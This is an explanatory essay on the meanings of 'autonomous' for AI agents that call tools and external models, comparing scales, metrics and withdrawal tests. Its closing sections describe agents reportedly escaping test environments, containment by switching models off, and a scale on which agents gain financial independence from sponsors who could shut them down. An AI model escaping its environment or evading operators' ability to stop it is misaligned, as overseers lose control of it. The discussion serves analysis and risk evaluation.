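# What "autonomous" means for AI agents that depend on tools and other models

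## The word "autonomous" and the agents it is applied to

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and chooses each step based on earlier results. Companies and researchers routinely call these systems autonomous. Most of them also rely on outside sources while they work. They search the web, run code, and sometimes send questions to a larger model that belongs to another company. Whether a system that relies on such sources is autonomous depends on the sense of the word, and writers on AI use it in at least four senses.

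The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek *autónomos*, which joins *auto-*, "self", to *nómos*, "law" or "custom". Merriam-Webster dates its first known use in English to 1673. Modern dictionaries apply it to countries and organisations that run their own affairs, and also to individual people, but the definitions for people differ. In Oxford Learner's Dictionaries, the entry for *autonomously* describes a person who can do things and make decisions "without help from anyone else", while the entry for *autonomy* describes acting and deciding "without being controlled by anyone else".

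Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without outside help, while self-direction is freedom from outside control over what to do and how. A retired woman whose nurse visits every morning can have self-direction without much self-sufficiency, because she needs help but may take orders from nobody. A soldier alone at a remote post gets no help and so has to be self-sufficient, but strict orders leave the soldier very little to decide.

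Engineers and lawyers use "autonomous" in a more modest sense for machines. The law school of the University of Queensland describes technological autonomy, at its most basic, as the ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators still set the goals and the rules, so a machine can be autonomous in this sense even if people have decided its entire purpose.

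Whether someone who gets help has still worked independently depends on the kind of help. A surveyor who measures a field alone and works out its area on a calculator has done the job independently, as almost everyone would agree. A student who phones an expert for every answer in an exam has not sat the exam alone, even if the student wrote down every word. The difference is better explained by what the help supplies than by whether the helper is a person, since the verdict on the student would be the same if the expert were a chatbot. The surveyor still has to know what to measure and which calculation to do, whereas the expert supplies what the exam is meant to test. For the same reason, using a calculator would count as cheating in a test of mental arithmetic. Nobody controlled the student, who chose freely to phone the expert, but the student was not self-sufficient.

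AI agents get help of both kinds, often within the same minute.

### How an agent works

Present-day agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. This trained model, called the base model, chooses the agent's next step. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. The harness, the software around the model, handles everything else, including running the loop, passing information to the model and carrying out its actions.

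Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the base model, and the model generates a response.
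3. The response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder".
4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to send it the accumulated record each time. In the command-line version of Codex, the harness runs on the user's machine and connects to the model over the internet, at an address the user can change. So even a very simple agent may use a base model that runs on someone else's computer.

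An agent's results therefore come from its model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating both working together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common shorthand, agent = model + harness, and warns that different frameworks use the same words differently ("scaffold" sometimes means the harness and sometimes only the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from). When Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's set-up on four scientific tasks, the information they gave the agent affected its results more than the size of its base model did.

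The harness also determines how much say a person has while the agent works. It may pause before certain actions until someone approves them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and execute them independently, and notes that such checkpoints govern it. On that view, autonomy is partly a setting that an operator can quickly raise or lower without changing the model.

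The word also appears often in definitions of "agent", where its meaning is still unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the field has no standard definition of an agent, and describes autonomy as the capacity to operate "without external guidance". The software developer Simon Willison has collected competing definitions for years in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, including one from Anthropic: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's definition treats tool use as compatible with autonomy. Under Lassiter and Bent's description, an agent that receives outside guidance might well not count as autonomous. Willison prefers a definition that leaves out "autonomously": "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

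### Tools, external models and oracles

A tool is anything the agent can call to do a defined job. Bolin's example configuration for Codex includes a shell for running commands, a web search, and a weather service that the user has connected. The base model has to work out that it needs a forecast, and for which place, before the weather service is useful.

An external model is a model other than the base model that the agent calls. Some are narrow, such as the specialist scientific models that Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agent. One of these estimates how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, and another predicts how RNA molecules fold. A general language model cannot simply replace them with its own knowledge, so the agent had to pick the right specialist, prepare the data and write the code to run it. Its instructions nonetheless described it as an "autonomous research agent".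 That description is not obviously wrong, because operating other people's models is a large part of what human scientists in these fields do. On one task, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, the researchers supplied a specialist that was weaker than the base model, and the correct choice was to ignore it.

Other external models are general-purpose and stronger than the base model. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation describes a cheaper "executor" model that runs the loop and can consult a more capable "advisor" model, which returns a plan or a correction. The executor decides when to call the advisor "like any other tool", so the call looks much like a web search in the harness's records. But the executor sends an empty request rather than a question. It only has to signal that it is time for advice, and Anthropic's server passes the advisor the whole transcript of the work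 so far.

Hugging Face distinguishes a tool, which is a function call, from a sub-agent, which has its own model, reasons independently and may call tools of its own. The advisor doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has its own model but no tools. For judging autonomy, it probably matters less whether a call is set up as a tool or a sub-agent than whether it returns a fact, a calculation, or the decision about what to do next.

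An oracle is a source whose answers the system takes as correct. A tool or an external model can play this role. The word has three uses in computing, which differ on whether the answers really are correct.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that, by definition, answers every question of one fixed kind correctly and in a single step. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939 to study what a machine could compute if it had such a device.

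Experimenters use the word "oracle" for correct information that they deliberately give a system. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software faults. They extracted five kinds of information from the known correct repair and the tests that come with each problem, including which code needs changing and which tests a repaired program must pass. They added this information to the agent's prompt and told the agent to trust it fully. They wanted to measure how much perfect information of each kind would help, so the resulting scores clearly do not show what the agent can do unaided.

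Software testers use the related term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a run has passed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies it to agent benchmarks, where a scoring rule compares the final outcome with an answer key. The rule always returns a verdict, which may be wrong. The paper cites work on a simulated airline service in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden policy violations, even where the final state matched the key. Deployed services usually have no complete key to check against. A test oracle that only scores finished work gives the agent no help, but being able to query the same answer key during the work is the most powerful kind of help an agent can have.

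The third use comes from coding products. *Oracle*, from the makers of the coding agent Amp, announced a tool of the same name that let the main agent consult a second model. At the time, the main agent ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and the oracle on OpenAI's o3, which was slightly slower and more expensive but very good at reviewing and debugging. One of the suggested prompts told the main agent to use the oracle as much as possible, "since it's smart", which is a much weaker guarantee than being correct. The name has remained, but the setup has changed. According to an October 2026 update to Amp's *Customize Your Dial*, users can no longer choose a separate model for the oracle in the product's settings. Amp's current documentation gives the role to a general helper that runs on the same model as the main agent, although users can install a plugin that restores a separate one. A reader who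 sees "the agent consulted an oracle" therefore needs to check what the oracle was.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical agent, a small model runs the loop. The agent can search the web, and at every step it consults a larger model that another company hosts. It finishes 60 of 100 test tasks with no person involved between the start of a task and its result, and its developers call it "fully autonomous".

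Suppose the task is to find out which of three towns had the most residents in 1950. The harness gives the task to the small model, which passes it to the larger model. The larger model suggests looking for the census tables. The small model issues a search, the harness runs it, and the results go into the record. The small model consults the larger model again before choosing its next step, and the process repeats until the small model returns the name of a town.

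Real systems come close to this. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a smaller model that runs the task "end-to-end" and consults a larger one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve. But the same company hosts both models, and the consultations are meant to be occasional. According to Anthropic's documentation, the smaller model continues without advice if a call to the advisor fails, and the design is a weaker fit for work in which every turn needs the stronger model's full capability. Amp's original oracle and main agent used models from different companies, but Amp's makers held back from pushing the main agent to use the oracle, partly to avoid unnecessary cost.

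The example agent is a more extreme case. It consults the larger model at every step, but it may not need to. Continuous dependence, in the strict sense, means that the work stops or fails when the outside source is removed. The score of 60 doesn't show whether that is true here, because the small model might finish 55 tasks alone, or only 5. Finding out would take an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system and measures how the results change.

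Four definitions of autonomy are in use, and each fixes on something different in this set-up:

- Autonomy as acting without human intervention: a system is autonomous if no person gives it any input between the start of a task and its result.
- Autonomy as self-sufficiency: a system is autonomous if it can do the task without outside help, whether that help comes from a person or a machine.
- Autonomy as self-government: a system is autonomous if it directs itself, so that nothing outside it controls what it does or how.
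- Autonomy as independence from a named party for a named task: a system is never autonomous in general, only autonomous from someone or something in doing some particular thing.

Applying these definitions requires deciding whether the larger model is part of the system and how much of the result comes from it. The example agent's developers have specified neither. The following sections apply each definition to this agent, starting with the one under which "fully autonomous" is most likely to be true.

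## Autonomy as acting without human intervention

Autonomy in AI agents is most often defined as the extent to which an agent works without human input. Only reliance on people reduces autonomy under this definition, so an agent can search the web or consult another company's model without becoming less autonomous.

### How lawmakers and researchers word it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "autonomy" in this sense. Article 3 defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, this means some independence "from human involvement" and some ability "to operate without human intervention".

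The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, describe a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that can run with no human involvement or intervention, "i.e. fully autonomously". A system needs very little autonomy to fall under the AI Act. It has enough if a person supplies an input and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The guidelines also count indirect human involvement, such as automated controls through which people delegate or supervise work. An agent that receives no human input during a task might therefore still not count as fully autonomous if someone is supervising it through such controls.

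The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly describes agentic AI as acting autonomously with limited human interaction, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The H, C and A levels for AI-assisted mathematics also sort results by how much people contributed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines autonomy in a footnote as how far an agent works without people directing or overseeing it. This ranges from doing exactly what a person asked for to deciding for itself what to do and how, with hardly any human involvement. The researchers call this usage informal. They also treat autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed.

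*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy a little more broadly, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It adapts its six levels of autonomy from the standard for self-driving vehicles. At A.0 the system can act only as its "principal", the party directing it, dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

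Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the direction to come from a person or a group of people in most cases, but they allow that it could come from another AI system. In the example agent, a small model consults another company's larger model at every step. The agent belongs near the bottom of their scale if the larger model's advice counts as direction and the small model always follows it, but at or near the top if only people can give direction.

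*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and most of the decisions, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
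| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. In their example, an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools is asked at each of five levels to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At Level 4, the agent does the research and asks for credentials when it needs them. At Level 5, it simply delivers a finished report.

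### Where tools fit

None of these scales marks an agent down for using ordinary tools, though the researchers put tools in different places.

Feng and colleagues count tool access towards "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, and use "autonomy" for how much an agent operates without user involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly separate tools from autonomy, counting them towards "efficacy", an agent's power to perceive and change its environment. A financial agent that can place trades has more efficacy than one that can only recommend them, even if both run unsupervised.

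*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, goes further and includes tool use in its definition of an autonomous agent. Under this definition, a language model controls the system, keeps a persistent state, makes multi-step plans, calls external tools and services, and can act without human approval at each step. A model with no tools would therefore not be an autonomous agent, however little human supervision it had. But once a system qualifies, its tools do not directly affect its level of autonomy, because the scheme records how tools are connected and the degree of human control on separate axes.

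Anthropic's study also includes tools in its definition of an agent, and gives running code and messaging other agents as examples of their use. Consulting another model would be ordinary tool use under that definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* likewise lists autonomy and tool use as separate factors that can decide whether a model counts as posing systemic risk.

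Tools can still affect the level indirectly. For example, an agent that gains the ability to change a database has new occasions to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate if they added a tool.

Treating tool use as separate from autonomy makes sense for a calculator or a search engine. It is harder to defend when the tool is an external model that decides what the agent does next, because the agent then gets its directions through a tool call.

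### When the user is another AI

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, "human or AI". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialist medical agent for information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become the chatbot's user by replying with clarifying questions, because it did not make the original request.

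The same rule applies when an agent consults a larger model. The agent makes the request, so the agent is the user and the larger model is what it uses. The larger model's advice is therefore not user involvement and does not change the agent's level, whether the advice is a single date or a complete plan. By the same reasoning, a human expert whom the agent consulted would not be its user either. Feng and colleagues' position here differs from the EU wording and from Anthropic's position, under both of which an expert's input would clearly be human involvement.

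The rule gives an odder result for the larger model. Its user is the small model, which calls on it at every step, and between calls it does nothing. This resembles Level 1, where the user is an operator who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, except that here the operator isn't making the plans. Feng and colleagues identify the user by who asked first, but they describe the levels by who plans and decides. The party that asks first usually also plans and decides, but not when a weak model consults a strong one.

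Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which the larger model's help could lower the agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without assistance. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it progressively more help in later rounds, starting with approvals and moving on to advice. The standby user can be a person or another AI agent. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to reach the chosen rate.

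Suppose the testers require the example agent to complete 60 of 100 tasks. If they treat the larger model as one of the agent's tools, the agent passes in the first round and gets Level 5. If they make the larger model the standby user, it can't help in the first round, and the small model might finish only 5 tasks. The agent would then probably get Level 3 or below. The final rounds of both tests could contain the same messages between the same two models, so a level from this test means little unless the testers report who or what acted as the user.

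### Three ways of measuring it

One way to measure autonomy is to time how long agents work without human intervention in actual use. Anthropic did this for its coding agent, Claude Code, by timing "turns", which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the very longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the whole cause. It suggests that users had also come to trust the agent more and were giving it more ambitious work.

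Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Newer users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Approval rates alone would therefore suggest that experienced users supervised the agent less closely, while interruption rates would suggest the opposite.

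Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a faster model shortens turns without any change in supervision. Reliance on another model would inflate the figure, because the clock keeps running while an agent waits for advice. An agent that consults an external model 40 times in a turn, at 15 seconds each, adds ten minutes to its measured autonomy.

The same study used Claude to score 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Higher scores meant that the agent appeared to be operating independently rather than following explicit human instructions. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, and retrieving patients' records for people who asked for them averaged 3.2. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for comparing actions than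 for judging any one of them.

These scores could easily miss reliance on another model. Anthropic could not reliably group customers' separate requests into sessions, so it scored each call individually, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. That context might show that another model had suggested the action. But the scale contrasts independence with human instructions, and it isn't clear that a model's suggestion should lower the score.

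Another way is to find the hardest work an agent can do without help from people. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent system can complete a task "without direct human intervention", and then put a number on it. They start from records of what agents did and group low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a document's titles. A task's complexity, k, is the number of the smallest such steps it contains. They calculate the success rate SR(k) for each class of tasks and choose a threshold H, for example 80%. The agent's autonomy is then the most complex class that it passes at that rate:

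Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

An agent that succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of three-step tasks and 50% of six-step tasks would have an autonomy of 3. The ranking of tasks is approximate. When Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring classes, it rated the supposedly harder task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

On this measure, any help that raises the success rate also raises autonomy, as long as no person provides it. Suppose the small model in the example could manage three-step tasks alone and eight-step tasks with the larger model's advice. Connecting it to the larger model would raise its autonomy from 3 to 8, although it would depend on another company for any task longer than three steps. This dependence may not matter to someone who only wants to know which jobs to hand over unsupervised, which is one of the uses Wang and colleagues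 have in mind, but it would matter if the other company's service went down.

The remaining approach is to count how often the agent turns to someone else. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, developed an Autonomy Score for agents that manage supply chains. An agent breaks its goals into N tasks. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of those tasks that it generated itself. The consultation rate, CR, is the share that required it to consult an outside decision-maker. The score combines them:

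Autonomy Score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The outside decision-makers can be people, other AI agents or software services, and a call to a language model can count as a consultation. So in principle, the score can capture the kind of dependence that turn duration and task complexity miss.

The score depends on how the scorer classifies the larger model's contributions. Suppose the example agent divides its census question into ten tasks, one from its user and nine of its own, and consults the larger model on all ten. With equal weights, IR is 0.9, CR is 1 and the score is 0.45. If the scorer counts only consultations with people, CR falls to 0 and the score rises to 0.95. A stricter scorer might attribute the nine tasks to the larger model's suggestions, so that the agent generated none of them,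 and give the same run a score of 0.

Trumpler and colleagues did not face this choice in their own experiment, a simulated beer supply chain, because they counted only requests to a simulated user, which approved everything. Even a score that included external models would be incomplete, because it would count the tasks that involved a consultation but would not measure what each consultation supplied. A one-word approval of the agent's plan would affect the score as much as a plan written entirely by the other model. A web search might also count, since it requests knowledge from an outside software service, though few people would think an agent less autonomous for looking something up.

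### The case for counting only people

The best reason to define autonomy by human involvement is that oversight and accountability depend on people. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer will want to know whether anyone approved the deletion, whether anyone could have stopped it, and who is responsible. A second model might catch the mistake, but nobody can fine or dismiss it if it approves the deletion instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want levels of autonomy because these help determine where and when an agent needs oversight. The European Commission tells providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design oversight measures.

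A definition that also treated help from machines as reducing autonomy could do harm. An unsupervised agent would be rated "less autonomous" once it consulted another model, and a reader could easily take the lower rating to mean that a person was supervising it.

Human involvement is also fairly easy to observe. A harness can log every approval, question and interruption, and counting them requires no theory of what is happening inside the model. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Determining which of two models produced the reasoning is much harder and requires at least an ablation.

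The logs have gaps, however. Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work afterwards. A developer who runs a task five times and keeps the best result has intervened, but the log of that run will not show it. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they also found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### The objection from the relay

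The main objection to this definition is that it gives the same rating to an agent that reasons and to one that only carries out another model's answers. A short program could act as a relay, forwarding every question to a larger model and carrying out whatever comes back. Under this definition, the relay is as autonomous as an agent that works everything out for itself, because no person is involved. If a human expert replaced the larger model and typed exactly the same answers, the relay would do nothing differently, but under the EU wording or Anthropic's it would drop from the top of the range to near the bottom. The rating therefore depends on whether the answers come from a person or a model, although it made no difference whether the student in the exam phoned a human expert or a chatbot.

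Defenders of the definition can reply that the relay's high rating is not a mistake, because the rating was never meant to measure capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined job. Anthropic's scores fit this view. Sending meeting reminders, an undemanding task, averaged 7.6 for autonomy, almost as high as trading cryptocurrency. Trumpler and colleagues state that their score does not measure reasoning quality. Over 240 runs of their simulation, higher autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the factory or the wholesaler.

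This is a good reply to anyone who reads "autonomous" as praise. People who use Wang and colleagues' measure can't give it, because that measure makes capability part of autonomy. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a relay connected to an excellent model may be very capable but still decides nothing. Anthropic describes a highly autonomous agent as one that makes its own decisions and barely involves people. These two conditions normally go together, since if no person is deciding what to do, the agent must be. But when an external model can make the decisions, the absence of people no longer shows that the agent directs itself.

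### The example agent under this definition

The developers say that no person gave the example agent any input between the start of a task and its result, so they can fairly call it autonomous in this sense. This applies to the 40 tasks it failed as well as the 60 it finished, except under Wang and colleagues' measure, which requires success. The agent's searches don't affect its autonomy. Its consultations with the larger model don't either, unless that model counts as a principal on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale or as an outside decision-maker in the Autonomy Score.

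The developers would still have to confirm that nobody approved actions along the way, answered the agent's questions or picked the best of several attempts. They would also have to confirm that the company hosting the larger model did not pass difficult queries to its staff.

The Commission uses the slightly stricter term "fully autonomous" for a system that can operate without any human involvement. 100 unattended runs are good evidence of this, provided that nobody was supervising them indirectly. Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale instead requires a product designed to give users no way to intervene except an off-switch. An agent built to ask for approval before a risky purchase would be at Level 4, even though it could complete all 100 runs without asking if none of them involved buying anything.

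## Autonomy as self-sufficiency

Under the second definition, a system is autonomous if it can do its task without outside help, whether from a person or a machine. The relay, the program that forwards every question to a larger model and carries out the answers, was autonomous under the first definition but isn't under this one. It can do nothing without the larger model.

### Why a driving standard dropped the word

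The plainest statement of this view comes from a car engineering standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021). It defines six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their levels of autonomy. The standard avoids the word "autonomous" and lists it among terms that are imprecise or often misused.

According to SAE International, robotics and AI researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions "independently and self-sufficiently". Over time, people stretched it to cover everything a system did, until it meant the same as "automated". The looser usage hides whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data. A driving system may indeed be autonomous if it performs all its functions by itself, but one that depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities is "cooperative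 rather than autonomous". (The standard also objects that automated vehicles do not govern themselves, which concerns another sense of the word.)

An outside entity can be a device as well as a person. A car that relied on roadside cameras to see around corners would be cooperative even if nobody ever looked at the pictures.

J3216, a standard for cooperative driving, first appeared in May 2020. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), covers communication between machines in traffic, including vehicles, traffic signals and devices that pedestrians carry. A car might share its position, announce its planned path or negotiate a merge with another car. But the standard says that nothing in it should suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

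"Cooperative" therefore has two meanings in these standards. In the 2021 passage, a cooperative system depends on outside entities, while in the 2025 standard it may work with them without depending on them. Only dependence bears on self-sufficiency, since a system can accept help it doesn't need, as when a driver who already knows the way takes directions from a passenger.

The levels of driving automation also contain a narrower rule about dependence. It concerns the fallback, which is the response when an automated system can no longer drive normally because something has broken or conditions are outside those it was built for. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system handles the problem itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. SAE International classifies a feature that relies on a remote person for the fallback as Level 3, however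 rarely it does so, because each feature has only one level and there are no fractional levels.

However, a Level 4 car can receive remote advice. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless car meets unexpected roadworks, and a remote person sends it a new path around them. In another, the car stops for a large object, and a remote assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag. The car does all the driving in both cases. If the remote person steers or brakes, the standard doesn't count that as driving automation.

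A Level 4 car might therefore be unable to finish some trips without advice, which would make it cooperative rather than autonomous. It would still be Level 4 because it can always stop safely by itself. The levels divide the work between an automated system and a human user, so they don't cover a car that gets its advice from another machine. Only the passage on "autonomous" makes no distinction between people and machines.

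### Self-sufficiency and self-direction as separate scales

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, argue against treating autonomy as a single quantity. They distinguish self-sufficiency, broadly an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness. Enoiu and Frasheri (2018), in *Test Agents*, make a similar distinction for software that tests other software, but they define self-sufficiency relative to a given task. Their version is more useful for judging claims about AI agents, because those claims are nearly always about tasks.

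A machine can be high on one scale and low on the other. The table lists four cases and the problem that Bradshaw and colleagues associate with each combination.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-direction** | A home thermostat installed outdoors in Antarctica (over-trust) | The same thermostat in an ordinary house (people may not understand the machine) |
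| **Low self-direction** | A car that a remote driver steers (burden on the operator) | An early Mars rover under close control from Earth (under-reliance) |

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than they were allowed to do. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because failure would have been so expensive. Over-trust is the opposite error, in which people let a machine run freely in a situation beyond its capabilities. Even when a machine is both very capable and free to act, people struggle to work with it if they can't tell what it is doing or why. This is hardly a problem with simple machines such as thermostats.

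Nobody intervenes in the work of either thermostat, so both would get the same rating under a definition based on human intervention. Two unsupervised agents would also be rated the same, even if one is left alone because it is competent and the other because its owner is careless.

A thermostat can be self-sufficient in one situation and not in another, even though its parts stay the same. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, because no machine or person can perform competently in every one. Enoiu and Frasheri add that an agent may manage a task alone now but need help with it later, when it is running low on resources. A claim that an agent is self-sufficient is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the tasks and conditions.

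Researchers still use the two scales for AI agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adopts both but varies only self-directedness. Participants read about an AI system that raised money by hacking bank accounts, and rated how far the system and its user had each caused the losses. When the user had chosen both the goal and the method, the average rating was 82 out of 100 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the AI had chosen the method, the averages were about 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. People evidently care who made the decision. This comparison doesn't show whether they would judge the AI differently if it had needed another model's help to carry out the hack.

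### The withdrawal test

Testers can check whether an agent is self-sufficient with a withdrawal test, which is a kind of ablation. They cut the agent off from an outside source of help, give it the same tasks as before and see which ones it can still do. The test doesn't penalise an agent for using help that it doesn't need. A definition that penalised every consultation would reward agents for refusing good advice.

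The test is simple in principle, but several details can change the result.

The harness may fail when the model would not. Suppose the harness in the running example waits for the larger model's reply before every step. If the testers block the connection, the agent will wait forever and complete nothing, even if the small model could have finished 55 tasks alone. The testers need to let the agent continue without advice, as Anthropic's advisor design does when a call fails.

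The timing of the removal also matters, because an agent that loses its adviser halfway through a task may already have the only advice it needed. Removing the adviser before the task begins tests what the agent can do alone, while removing it partway through tests how the agent would cope with an outage.

Agents can also find substitutes. If an agent loses access to one large model and uses the web to reach another, it has shown only that it doesn't depend on the first model's owner. To test whether it can do the task without help, testers would have to block every similar source of help.

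Finally, the testers have to decide what counts as coping. A Level 4 car passes if it can stop safely, even if it can't finish the trip. In one of SAE International's examples, the car's main electrical system fails and the automated driver uses backup power to stop the car safely. An AI agent that loses its adviser while moving a company's customer records might likewise be unable to finish but still leave the records in order. That would be valuable to the company, but it would not support most capability claims, which are about finishing the task.

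SAE International thinks that no complete set of tests could establish a driving automation feature's level, so it has manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do. AI developers can't really do the same with self-sufficiency. They may intend an agent to work alone, but its abilities come largely from training, and often nobody knows what it can do until someone tests it. A withdrawal test on 100 tasks can at least establish whether the agent is self-sufficient on those tasks, provided that the testers run each one several times to allow for luck.

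#### Sources used once, at intervals and continuously

Withdrawing a source has different effects depending on when the agent uses it.

An agent may need a supplier only once. For example, a user might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run an agent on it at home. The publisher could have refused to release the model, but after the download, the computer's owner can switch off that copy and the publisher can't.

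An agent may instead use a source at intervals, such as a stronger model it consults when it gets stuck. If the company hosting that model decides to refuse its next request, the agent keeps working until it needs advice again, which could be minutes or weeks later.

When an agent needs a source continuously, the supplier can stop the agent's work at almost any moment. The source is usually a base model that runs on another company's servers. The agent sends the model a request at every step, so the agent stops soon after the company closes the account or has an outage.

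How often an agent uses a source is a poor guide to how much the agent depends on it. A Level 3 car might call on its remote fallback person only once a year, but be unable to handle that situation without them.

### Why risk evaluators care

Anyone who supplies something an agent needs can stop the agent by withholding it, which is reassuring if the agent misbehaves. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news story relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes incidents that raised fears of agents escaping their test environments. Engineers had so far contained the consequences by switching the models off, but security experts warned that this could become harder if copies kept running on other machines.

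Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe today's agents as "resource-dependent", because a human operator provides their computing power and their access to tools. At the first level of their scale, a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computers and the means of payment, and can end the agent's work by shutting down the process or cancelling its credentials. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own money and can expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

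E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs, in order, are for running its model, for outside tools and other companies' models, for computers and storage, for transaction fees, and for failed attempts. Suppose an agent expects to earn $100 a week and spends $50 on its own model, $30 on another company's larger model, $15 on computers, $2 on fees and $8 on failed attempts. Its costs come to $105, so it needs a sponsor. Dropping the larger model would save $30, but the agent could do without a sponsor only if its income fell by less than $25.

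At the second level, an agent pays its own costs, so a sponsor no longer controls it, but the company that runs its server can still shut it down.

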